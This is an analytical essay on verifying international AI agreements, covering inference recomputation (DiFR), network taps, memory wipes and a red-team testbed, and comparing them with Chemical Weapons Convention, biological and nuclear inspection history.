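Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but a single answer takes many billions of additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the server is handling together.

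The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two candidates are almost tied. Because the model generates each token from the ones before it, that change can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers.

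Someone has to decide how much difference between answers the verifier should tolerate. A verifier who required identical answers would constantly accuse honest operators, but one who accepted any difference would let a dishonest operator substitute a cheaper model or hide information in small variations of the output.

### How DiFR sets the tolerance

DiFR tests whether a provider produced its answers with the model and settings that it declared. At each step, a model gives every candidate token a score. The software adds some randomness and picks the token with the highest total:

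total = score + temperature × random number

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so a verifier who has the seed can reproduce them exactly. Rounding is then the only legitimate reason for the two sides' results to differ. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Where the tokens differ, the verifier calculates

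gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token

Rounding could easily have changed the choice if the totals are 12.31 and 12.30, but it is a poor explanation if they are 12.31 and 9.80. The verifier caps extreme gaps between totals, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest. This takes fairly little compute because a chip can process a finished answer in one pass, often three to five times faster than it could write it.

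Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three openly released models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using two generations of Nvidia chip, the A100 and H200. They collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups ran the model correctly but on different hardware or software, while others contained a deliberate fault.

The method easily detected a model that used 4-bit numbers instead of the declared 16-bit ones, a common way to save money. It scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, with false alarms held to 1%. A subtler cost-cutting change, compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, DiFR's standard score did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 when the honest runs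 came from both generations of chip. A few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

Setting the tolerance also took judgement. Honest runs of the largest model on one widely used software package produced gaps about as large as those from the compressed working memory, and Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the honest group in their main analysis. Two governments would have to negotiate decisions like this, and a state whose companies used the excluded package would object. The relevant experience comes from running models for customers, which engineers can do without training one.

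DiFR requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless the owner arranges access. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a fast method drafts text for the main model to check. They also used only Nvidia chips, so their results don't show how wide the tolerance would have to be between, say, an American and a Chinese chip. Confirming that an answer was generated as claimed also doesn't show what else the cluster did that day.

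A second version of the method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values, and needs only two tokens to detect the use of 4-bit numbers. But the provider has to save and send extra data, and the snapshots can't show that the provider chose its tokens fairly. In the hardest test, TOPLOC, an earlier method of this kind, needed 32 bytes per token to match the new version's results at about seven.

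Providers have their own reasons to want such checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The fault went unnoticed for weeks, even though Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable models. This is only one incident, but it suggests that people who build a model won't necessarily notice when something is wrong with how it runs.

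### Exact repetition and cryptographic proof

A verifier could avoid negotiating a tolerance by repeating the original arithmetic exactly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya on MIRI's website, lists what the operator would have to record, including the chip type, the exact parameters, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests each chip processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment during inference.

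With this information, Cankaya reproduced in software the rounding of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a slow proof of concept, and Cankaya thinks making it faster would take engineering but no new science. That work would suit a team that knows in detail how chips do arithmetic. Exact repetition makes cheating harder, but it requires more complete records from honest operators.

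Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to repeat the work. They prove cryptographically that someone did a calculation correctly, while keeping chosen inputs, such as a model's parameters, secret. But they are slow to generate. zkLLM, a research system, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A 2,000-token answer needs about 2,000 passes, or some 18 days, which Karvonen and colleagues consider impractical.

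Cankaya is more hopeful, because a verifier only has to check a sample of the work. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the total is false, however large the cluster. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would occupy one chip for 28 days, or 28 chips for one day. Any government could afford that, though proofs for the largest models would cost more. But these proofs use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the two results still differ slightly and someone again has to set a tolerance.

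### Amodo's pilot

Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in Sheffield to check that the data leaving the rack comes from declared inference. The system combines DiFR with network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. It has not yet produced any error rates.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe an inspection in which taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world turn the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data. An auditor would keep the fingerprints and could later demand the data behind any of them. If the operator had changed the data, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The auditor could then use recomputation to check whether the declared model would have produced that data. In *The Fundamentals and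 Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Taps on the much busier cables inside it would be considerably harder to introduce.

Amodo has published tests of two components. It first tested whether a tap can make fingerprints quickly enough. A 400-gigabit link carries about 50 gigabytes a second, or 595 million packets a second if they are all the smallest permitted size. The fingerprints also have to be long enough to avoid accidental matches. For fingerprints with N possible values, the first accidental match comes on average after about √(πN/2) packets. At the highest packet rate, that would take about nine seconds with 64-bit fingerprints and more than a thousand years with 128-bit ones.

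Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports live tests in which an ordinary 32-core server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. A specialised network processor, which had seemed the more natural choice, reached only 162 gigabits a second. The traffic was artificial, and Amodo tested neither the 800-gigabit links already in use nor the 1.6-terabit links that data centres are starting to install. Using servers would also require roughly one for every monitored link, so Amodo plans to try smaller custom circuits.

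The second component is proof of secure erasure, the test that fills a machine's memory with random data. Sending enough data to fill a large rack would take two to three hours, so in Amodo's version the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. A cheat might then leave some memory free and calculate the missing values only when the verifier asks for them. To counter this, Amodo limits the time the machine has to reply. If the limit is one millisecond, the processor can carry out about 40,900 calculation steps, but Amodo arranged the data so that rebuilding a missing value takes at least 65,536.

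Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from measurements on smaller equipment, that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the tray's working time, which an operator might accept. But the estimate excludes the disks. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, so wiping the tray's 15 terabytes could take more than a day unless engineers find a way to wipe several disks at once or move them elsewhere.

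Amodo first published wipe times that ignored part of the security requirement and later corrected them. Most of the difficulties in both tests concerned operating systems, memory speeds and cryptography, so experience training a large language model would have been no particular advantage in solving them.

### Lucid Computing's test bed

Nobody tried to cheat in Amodo's component tests. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to run tests in which someone does. Lucid, a startup that develops verification equipment, is installing its devices on two servers with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total. The servers belong to an unnamed government-funded European research institute and will run its real workloads during the tests.

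The project checks an operator's claims about where its chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. One device starts before the server, checks the server's basic software and signs its power readings. Protected areas on the chips report which model is present, and a special network card limits and measures traffic. A separate computer compares this data with the operator's signed list of jobs, so anyone cheating would have to make several instruments give consistent false readings.

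The institute supplies the red team, which tries to defeat the system. It writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid. Before testing begins, both sides agree on how they will publish the results, including failures. The attacks will cover the hardware, the signed reports, the power readings and the network. This arrangement is more credible than a company testing its own product, but outsiders will find it hard to judge the red team's skill while the institute is anonymous.

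Lucid has published targets but no results so far. It wants to estimate computing work from power readings to within 10%, detect chips that are moved without permission, detect network traffic above an agreed limit and fix every serious vulnerability the testers find. Even if it met the first target, a lot of computing could go unnoticed at the largest scale. Ten per cent of Meta's Llama 3 run is 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half of what it takes to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The targets also include no limit on false alarms.

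Lucid's test uses about a thousandth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and considers the number of devices and proving that they are installed correctly the hardest parts. The system also can't detect chips that an operator never declared. In a progress review that Lucid cites, Amodo rated physical security and tap installation as behind schedule and found that nobody had started attacking recomputation systems to look for weaknesses.

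Researchers without their own data centre have few places to do such work. Lucid Computing's Lab Access Program offers them free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish their findings. The site has one cabinet, and Lucid doesn't guarantee that it will contain AI chips.

### Who did the work

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification. Milton put total spending on technical research for international agreements at under £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million, and counted fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three have more than five full-time staff.

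Milton runs Amodo and wrote the article to persuade the UK government to fund verification, partly through a new team at its AI Security Institute. Milton describes this as "talking our own book". A modest British grant appears to achieve more if the field looks small, so Milton has a reason to count narrowly. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Many of them presumably work on related subjects such as cryptography, or study verification part-time, so both figures could be right. Neither figure would include people doing secret government work.

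Most of the DiFR work took place at MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The paper's other affiliations are Harvard, the research organisation FAR AI and Anthropic, a company that trains leading models. Amodo's engineers specialise in hardware. Lucid's co-founder Kristian Rönn supervises research on the security of AI systems, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*. The think tank RAND was also hiring engineers to work on prototypes in the spring.

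The same people work on several of these projects. Luke Marks is an author of both DiFR and the tap design. Mauricio Baker, who set out the main verification tasks in his analysis of international agreements, contributed to Cankaya's study of taps. When people in this field agree that a method is promising, they may be agreeing with colleagues who helped develop it.

These groups are mainly American and British, and none is Chinese. Much of the available support comes from charities and research organisations. The workshop's organisers, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, offered small research grants, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving ran a programme for people starting new verification groups. The clearest case of government support is the European institute that hosts Lucid's test.

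None of the published accounts mentions anyone who came from a national model programme. Affiliations show only where people work now, so an engineer or two may have such a background, but the programmes themselves played no visible part. Milton notes that the UK trains no frontier models (those among the most capable in the world), yet one of the few pilots is in Sheffield. A state can evidently host early verification work without building such models.

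Developers of verification prototypes still need models to test them on. Karvonen and colleagues could test DiFR because Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had released the parameters of their Llama and Qwen models. Lucid needed an institute with a working cluster and staff willing to install experimental devices in it. Public computing centres can provide both the cluster and the staff, even if nobody uses the centres to train a national model.

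The prototypes also focus on tasks where training experience matters least. They deal with finished models, network cables, memory and power, while the workshop's participants listed checks on training as a subject for future research. According to Cankaya, checks on training lag partly because they require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest connections, whereas a tap at the edge of a small group of chips is enough to monitor inference.

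Researchers who want to test checks on training also need a full set of training records, including the data, checkpoints and logs of every fault. Meta and Alibaba released their models' parameters but not these records. A national programme that kept its records could alter one section, give them to Amodo or a university group, and see whether the checkers find the change.

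## How the chemical industry shaped Chemical Weapons Convention inspections

Like researchers who develop checks on AI training, the diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention needed real sites to test their ideas, and some chemical companies cooperated. The convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in April 1997, and international inspectors have since visited commercial plants as well as military sites.

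Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors visit commercial plants because most ingredients of chemical weapons also have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants. Inspectors therefore needed a way to tell whether a plant made only what its owner declared, and owners wanted them to do this without learning the recipes for their products.

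### Why the companies joined the talks

Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War and then lobbied successfully against US ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. Attitudes changed after the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of US production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would have looked terrible. They also preferred to influence the treaty early rather than accept a text that others had written.

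*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) dates the industry's active interest to about 1987, when a treaty suddenly seemed within reach. In October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association formally backed the treaty, with reservations. It wanted protection for commercial secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production, and said that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. They offered advice on inspection procedures and data reporting, and their representatives began to meet the negotiators in Geneva.

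The companies did not decide whether there would be inspections. The Soviet Union resisted mandatory visits to its territory for years, but in August 1987 it accepted inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, considers political change in the Soviet Union the critical influence on the creation of the inspecting body. After the Soviet Union accepted inspections, much of the remaining argument was about how inspectors would work, which chemical engineers knew a lot about.

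### The Canberra conference

The largest meeting between governments and the industry took place in Canberra in September 1989. Australia and the United States had first planned it as a conference on trade in weapons ingredients. Many developing countries feared that export controls would hold back their industries, so the organisers changed the theme to the treaty. Sixty-six states attended, and the industry delegates represented about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity.

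For the first time, the industry's representatives jointly promised to work with governments towards a global ban. They set up a permanent forum to advise the negotiators in Geneva. The CMA announced a voluntary programme, covering 175 US firms, to review exports and report suspicious orders to the government. Sales staff are well placed to spot such orders because they know how much of a solvent a customer of a given size normally buys.

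Most participants considered the conference a success, but none of the results that Bernauer lists is an inspection rule. The conference mattered mainly because it brought the two groups together and made it harder for the companies to oppose the treaty later. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group on chemical weapons, said afterwards that the industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required. Carpenter had an interest in that account, so it is worth checking against the treaty's individual provisions.

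### Which chemicals and which plants

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains the weapons agents, such as sarin, and affects few companies. The table shows the rules for the other two schedules and for a group of organic chemicals that are not on any list. The plant numbers are the Office of Technology Assessment's rough estimates from 1993.

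| Group | Example | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to inspection | US plants above the declaration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 200–300 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in both weapons and industry | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | About 1,000 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | At least 10,000 |

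These lists and amounts are difficult to trace to the companies. Adolf von Wagner, who chaired the final negotiations, explained them in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He credits other diplomats with much of the work, including Graham Cooper, the British delegation's technical adviser, who worked on the lists. The amounts that trigger a Schedule 3 inspection ended up near the top of the range under discussion. That suited producers, but a dozen developing countries had also asked for a lighter system.

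The industry influenced the rules for unlisted chemicals more visibly. Earlier drafts focused on plants that made listed chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. This addressed a weakness in the drafts, because a plant that makes phosphorus-based pesticides may have equipment suitable for making nerve agents even if it has never produced a listed chemical. The negotiators widened the rules considerably, though less than the companies had proposed. The US government first favoured the proposal but later worried about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to spare their young industries from inspections.

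Governments had thought of something similar first, which weakens the case that technical knowledge improved the treaty here. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) traces the idea of additional, less predictable inspections to working papers that the West German and British governments had circulated by the spring of 1989. The European industry association wanted these inspections to check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The companies also had a commercial reason to favour wide coverage, since it would spread the burden to their competitors abroad. Only four years earlier, the CMA had opposed any expansion.

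The treaty covers many plants but allows few inspections, with a limit of 20 a year in any one country for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined. About 11,000 US plants fell into those groups, according to the 1993 estimates. If each inspection covered one plant, the average plant could expect to be inspected once every 550 years. Unless inspectors chose sites well, a cheat would have faced little risk of being caught by them.

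### A trial inspection in a working plant

Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found that it was very hard to estimate the resources a future inspectorate would need without trial inspections at existing facilities. Governments then organised such trials in their own countries.

Surviving reports document at least 17 trial inspections in nine countries by 1992. The United Kingdom held six; West Germany, Switzerland and the United States held at least two each; and Australia, Canada, Egypt, Spain and Yugoslavia held at least one each. Several appear in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). The real total was probably higher, because an earlier round of consultations on such trials had already ended with a chairman's summary, the Conference on Disarmament's *National trial inspections* (1989).

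One West German trial inspection took place on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical complex. According to the official account (Conference on Disarmament, 1989), the plant made a Schedule 2 chemical for only a few weeks a year and about 30 other products the rest of the time. It had ten times the capacity it needed for the Schedule 2 chemical, and its operators could switch to another product within a week. Inspectors could therefore learn little from the equipment alone about what the plant had been making.

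Government experts acted as the international inspectorate. They sent the company a questionnaire and visited two weeks before the inspection to agree on which areas they would enter, where they would take samples and which documents they would read. Some of the data would stay locked up at the plant afterward. The inspectors would not see the temperature, pressure and duration of the reaction, because these were part of the company's know-how.

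On the day of the inspection, five inspectors compared the plant's purchases of raw material with its production, sales and stocks. They read receipts, storage papers, weight cards and the plant's diary, with the names of suppliers and customers covered up. The method is ordinary bookkeeping and some chemistry. If a plant buys enough raw material for 100 tonnes of product but can account for only 90, the inspectors have to find out what happened to the rest. They can take the expected yield from the scientific literature, so the company does not have to reveal its own process.

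The inspectors also combined their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and a class of carbon compounds called aromatics. The managers had said that none of these should be present. Sarin contains phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulphur and chlorine, so finding any of the listed substances would have been suspicious. If the test found none of them, a competitor who saw the result would have learned almost nothing about the recipe.

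The figures matched the company's declaration, and the mixture contained no trace of weapons agents. The inspectors concluded that a large chemical company could hardly falsify its figures, because so many of its documents depend on one another. They did not think this would hold for small firms or isolated plants. They also recognised that the company could have made the same chemical elsewhere in the complex. Tracking quantities through the whole site would give better evidence than closely examining one set of pipes.

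The trial shows that inspectors could examine a complicated plant in one day without seeing its most valuable secrets. It provides much less evidence about whether they would catch a cheat, because the organisers had planted no violation for them to find. The inspectors worked for the government, but they depended on the plant's managers to explain which tanks and pipes belonged to the process, and a hostile manager could have made the inspection much harder.

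### Britain's own secret sites and managed access

Inspectors who visit only declared plants cannot find an undeclared weapons factory. The treaty therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of a suspected site in another. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes the original idea as a dramatic last resort. The suspected site might be a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and its owner would have to prove that the base had no chemical weapons without revealing what other weapons it held.

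Britain first suggested that a state could offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. Bernauer credits this proposal with preparing the way for the 1987 Soviet policy change, although the Soviet Union then went further and accepted inspections without such alternatives.

The British government also held six practice challenge inspections at its own sites over two years, a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). It wanted to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the talks. It presented its analysis in Geneva in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

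Greco mentions four British trials at military facilities, presumably among the six, that used a method called random selective access. In a typical version, the inspectors pick some of the rooms or containers at random and the host opens only those. Suppose a depot has 200 similar stores and ten of them contain chemical weapons. Inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one store contains them, the chance falls to 10%. Inspectors who repeat a sample of an AI training run face the same trade-off between limiting access and detecting violations.

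Britain concluded that inspectors could do useful work even where it stored nuclear weapons, without learning anything they should not. West Germany reached a similar conclusion after a trial inspection of an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. Its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) found that experts could dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons with fairly high certainty by combining random checks with indirect signs. But both governments were assessing their own sites and wanted a treaty they could accept.

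The final treaty uses managed access for challenge inspections. The inspected state may restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. Von Wagner says that even in exceptional cases, at least individual inspectors must be able to enter certain parts of the site. Managed access is one of the treaty's inspection rules most clearly linked to practical trials. However, those trials drew mostly on the experience of defence ministries, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that military secrets had caused the negotiators much more difficulty than commercial ones.

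### Facility agreements and the Confidentiality Annex

A facility agreement sets out in advance how inspectors will work at a particular plant, including where they may go and which records must stay there. Drafts of the treaty already contained a model agreement before the West German trial, and the experts used it to prepare their inspection. According to Greco, chemical companies strongly supported facility agreements because they could be adapted to each plant's peculiarities. Sweden thought the system too expensive and proposed dropping it so that inspectors could visit more places. The final treaty required agreements for Schedule 2 plants, unless both sides waive them, and made them optional for plants with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals.

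The Confidentiality Annex, which France proposed in 1989, governs what happens to information after inspectors collect it. In the draft that Greco examined, information counted as confidential if the state that supplied it said so, or if the head of the inspectorate judged that its release could cause damage. Each inspectorate employee would sign a secrecy agreement that still applied after they left the job. The draft gave companies no formal say in what was confidential, so they would have to persuade their governments. The industry later said it had contributed to the annex but did not identify which parts.

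A company's engineers can tell which temperature readings would reveal details of a process. The inspectorate could hardly write sensible confidentiality rules without such advice, but the people giving it might label too much information confidential.

### Whether industry's advice improved verification

The companies' advice made inspections easier to carry out and governments more willing to accept them. Their support probably also helped the treaty win US Senate approval in April 1997, because strong opposition from such a large industry would have given reluctant senators a good argument against it. It is less certain that the companies made inspections better at finding violations.

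The chemical industry's own later view of the inspection system is a reason for doubt. In 2008 the world's main chemical associations, through the International Council of Chemical Associations, submitted *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* to a conference reviewing the treaty. The paper describes routine inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. It argues that a state with a specific suspicion should request a challenge inspection, and that the inspectorate should not make routine visits more intensive.

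The industry's account had some historical basis. Von Wagner had also written in 1992 that routine visits were meant to build confidence steadily, while challenge inspections would deal with concrete suspicions. But he also expected routine visits to offer reasonable assurance against the misuse of plants, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed detecting violations among the purposes of the whole system. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. If routine visits are not meant to detect violations and states do not request challenge inspections, inspectors are unlikely to discover a company making weapons ingredients in a civilian plant.

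The associations were also wary of sampling. They pointed to unsettled questions about safety, waste and what would count as passing or failing, but did not think resolving them was urgent. These problems are real, but the West German inspectors had taken samples in a working plant 19 years earlier and protected its recipe, with the company's help. A company that does not want a sample to leave its site can keep raising technical problems, and an inspectorate without good chemists of its own would struggle to tell which ones are serious.

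Some of the industry's other advice could have made inspections stricter. The associations wanted inspectors to concentrate on the riskiest plants. They also complained that more than half of the treaty's members had not passed the national laws it required, and that some plants remained undeclared as a result. They asked for inspectors who could read the data from a modern control room, where computers record each reaction and may hold the only documentation. Inspectors trained on older plants would need retraining. An engineer's sense of normal chip utilisation goes out of date in a similar way.

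The treaty's definitions had also become outdated. The negotiators had distinguished between a plant site, which a state declares, and a plant within it, which inspectors visit. By 2008 many plants stood in industrial parks, where a manager provided services to several unrelated companies but had no control over their operations and sometimes could not let inspectors into their premises. Companies had also begun to outsource steps of production, so one chemical might pass through several firms, some of which had nothing to declare. People who work in an industry notice such changes early, which is a good reason to keep consulting them after a treaty is in force.

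### The drug industry and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable inspection system. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and to accept visits. PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, would accept investigations of specific suspicions under strict conditions, but opposed routine visits to its members' sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. The United States argued that the protocol would endanger national security and business secrets without making compliance easier to verify.

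Drug companies differed from chemical companies in more than public spirit. Some already came under the chemical treaty, including a few that made toxic cancer drugs, but biology makes secrets harder to protect and materials harder to account for. A company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, which can be copied from a few cells. Comparing raw materials with products, as the West German inspectors did, is much less useful when the contents of a small vial can grow to fill a tank in days. AI developers have a similar problem with their models' parameters.

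The companies' opposition was only one reason for the failure. The US government also wanted to protect its biodefence laboratories, and many officials doubted that visits would find a hidden weapons programme. Still, the case shows that firms can use their expertise to argue against inspections as well as to design them. A government that relies on those firms for technical advice cannot easily tell whether a measure they call impossible would just be expensive for them, so it needs some experts who do not work for companies facing inspection.

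### Finland's chemists

Finland developed such experts without ever having a weapons programme. By the end of 1989, its government had declared that it possessed no chemical weapons. The country had a civilian chemical industry, including the state-owned company Kemira, which made fertilisers and industrial chemicals, but this industry could not match those of the United States or West Germany. Finland took part in the conference that negotiated the treaty, but not as a member.

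From the early 1970s, Finnish university chemists worked on the narrow problem of how to take a sample and prove whether it contained a chemical weapon. In September 1988 a Finnish scientist, Marjatta Rautio, presented the project's thirteenth report (Conference on Disarmament, 1988). The reports, known as the Blue Books, covered sampling methods, instruments and standard procedures. Later volumes included a basic training course and the results of an international comparison in which laboratories tested their procedures on simulated samples from a military site. In December 1991 Finland and the Netherlands submitted a joint paper on how to accredit laboratories for this work. The Finnish group is now VERIFIN, a permanent institute at the University of Helsinki that still analyses samples and trains chemists from other countries.

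To recognise a nerve agent, a laboratory needs reference measurements of the real substance, so it has to make or obtain tiny amounts. The treaty allows this for research, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare it. The Finns therefore needed some experience handling the forbidden substances, but not a factory or an arsenal. They also worked on the problem for about two decades before the treaty was finished, a chance very few AI verification groups have had.

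Finnish chemists are very good at identifying the chemicals in a sample, but somebody at the plant has to decide which of dozens of pipes to take the sample from, and a plant engineer will usually be better at that. A small country that wanted a role in AI verification could specialise in a similar way, for example in comparing repeated computations. It would need some chips and good engineers, but not a leading model. It would still depend on others for knowledge of very large clusters.

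### Who would play this part in AI

The chemical companies were useful partly because the same firms owned the plants, employed the engineers, knew which information was secret and could make ratification difficult. In AI, this ownership, expertise and political influence are spread across different organisations.

Leading developers know the most about training runs and would have the most valuable secrets to protect. But a limit on AI training would restrict their main business, whereas by the 1980s the CMA's members no longer made the weapons that the treaty would ban. The developers' advice would still be worth having, but governments should expect it to reflect competition between them. For example, Anthropic's recommendation of a lower compute threshold resembles the chemical companies' 1991 proposal. A lower threshold would bring more training runs under the rules, both Anthropic's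 own and its competitors'.

Cloud operators own many of the buildings that inspectors would visit, but they may not know what a customer is training. They are much like the manager of an industrial park, who runs the site but cannot speak for the companies on it. An agreement would have to say whether the operator or the customer must declare a training run, and which of them must give inspectors access to the records. Settling this at the start would be better than discovering the gap years later, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's members did.

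Chip makers are more like the chemical firms that promised in Canberra to report suspicious orders. They could notice an odd purchase, but they rarely see how a customer uses the chips.

In 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies that dealt in chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention to seminars about their obligations, and only 110 took part. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have less trouble finding the relevant companies, which are few enough to meet with them regularly. But if only a handful of firms can supply the expertise, each has more power to refuse to help or to shape the rules in its own favour.

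Most national model programmes are too small to have the influence the chemical industry had, because they own few of the sites that would matter and could not block an agreement. They could still provide somewhere to practise inspections, as the West German plant and the British bases did. A government that owns a cluster can order a trial inspection there, with a planted violation, without having to persuade a company. A programme that rents its chips abroad would first need permission from the data centre's owner.

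## Nuclear and seismic verification with and without the technology at home

Inspectors in the West German chemical trial could determine what the plant had made from paperwork and a simple test, without seeing the reaction. Plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges are harder to check this way, because the machines are their most valuable secret and the way they are connected is some of the best evidence of what the plant is producing. The states that owned such plants designed the inspections for them. States without nuclear weapons, however, did much of the work on detecting nuclear tests, using instruments hundreds or thousands of kilometres from the explosions.

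### Why inspectors had to enter the centrifuge hall

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while nuclear weapons typically use about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Each machine separates the two only a little, so operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. With enough machines and time, the same technology can make either reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium, as the National Academies' *Workshop Context* explains.

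Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) modelled plants of three sizes, the smallest with a capacity of 500,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much takes about 5,000 units from natural uranium, or about 1,200 from reactor fuel enriched to 5%. In theory, the smallest plant could do this in less than four days from natural uranium and in less than one day from reactor fuel. In practice, the operator would first have to rearrange the pipes or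 pass the gas through the machines several times, and an inspector in the centrifuge hall might notice.

The owners had good reason to keep outsiders away, because the IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries and anyone who saw the machines up close might learn how to build them. The case of A. Q. Khan showed how much one person could take, although he was an employee and not an inspector. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

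In PNNL's oral history *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that the agency's inspectors asked to enter the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo and were refused. They could look around outside, but from there they could not rule out that someone was diverting uranium or enriching it above the declared level.

### A decade of deadlock and a compromise

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study of American, British and German government documents, reports that states and inspectorates argued for more than ten years about access to the sensitive parts of these plants. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors working under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should look for undeclared material and activities.

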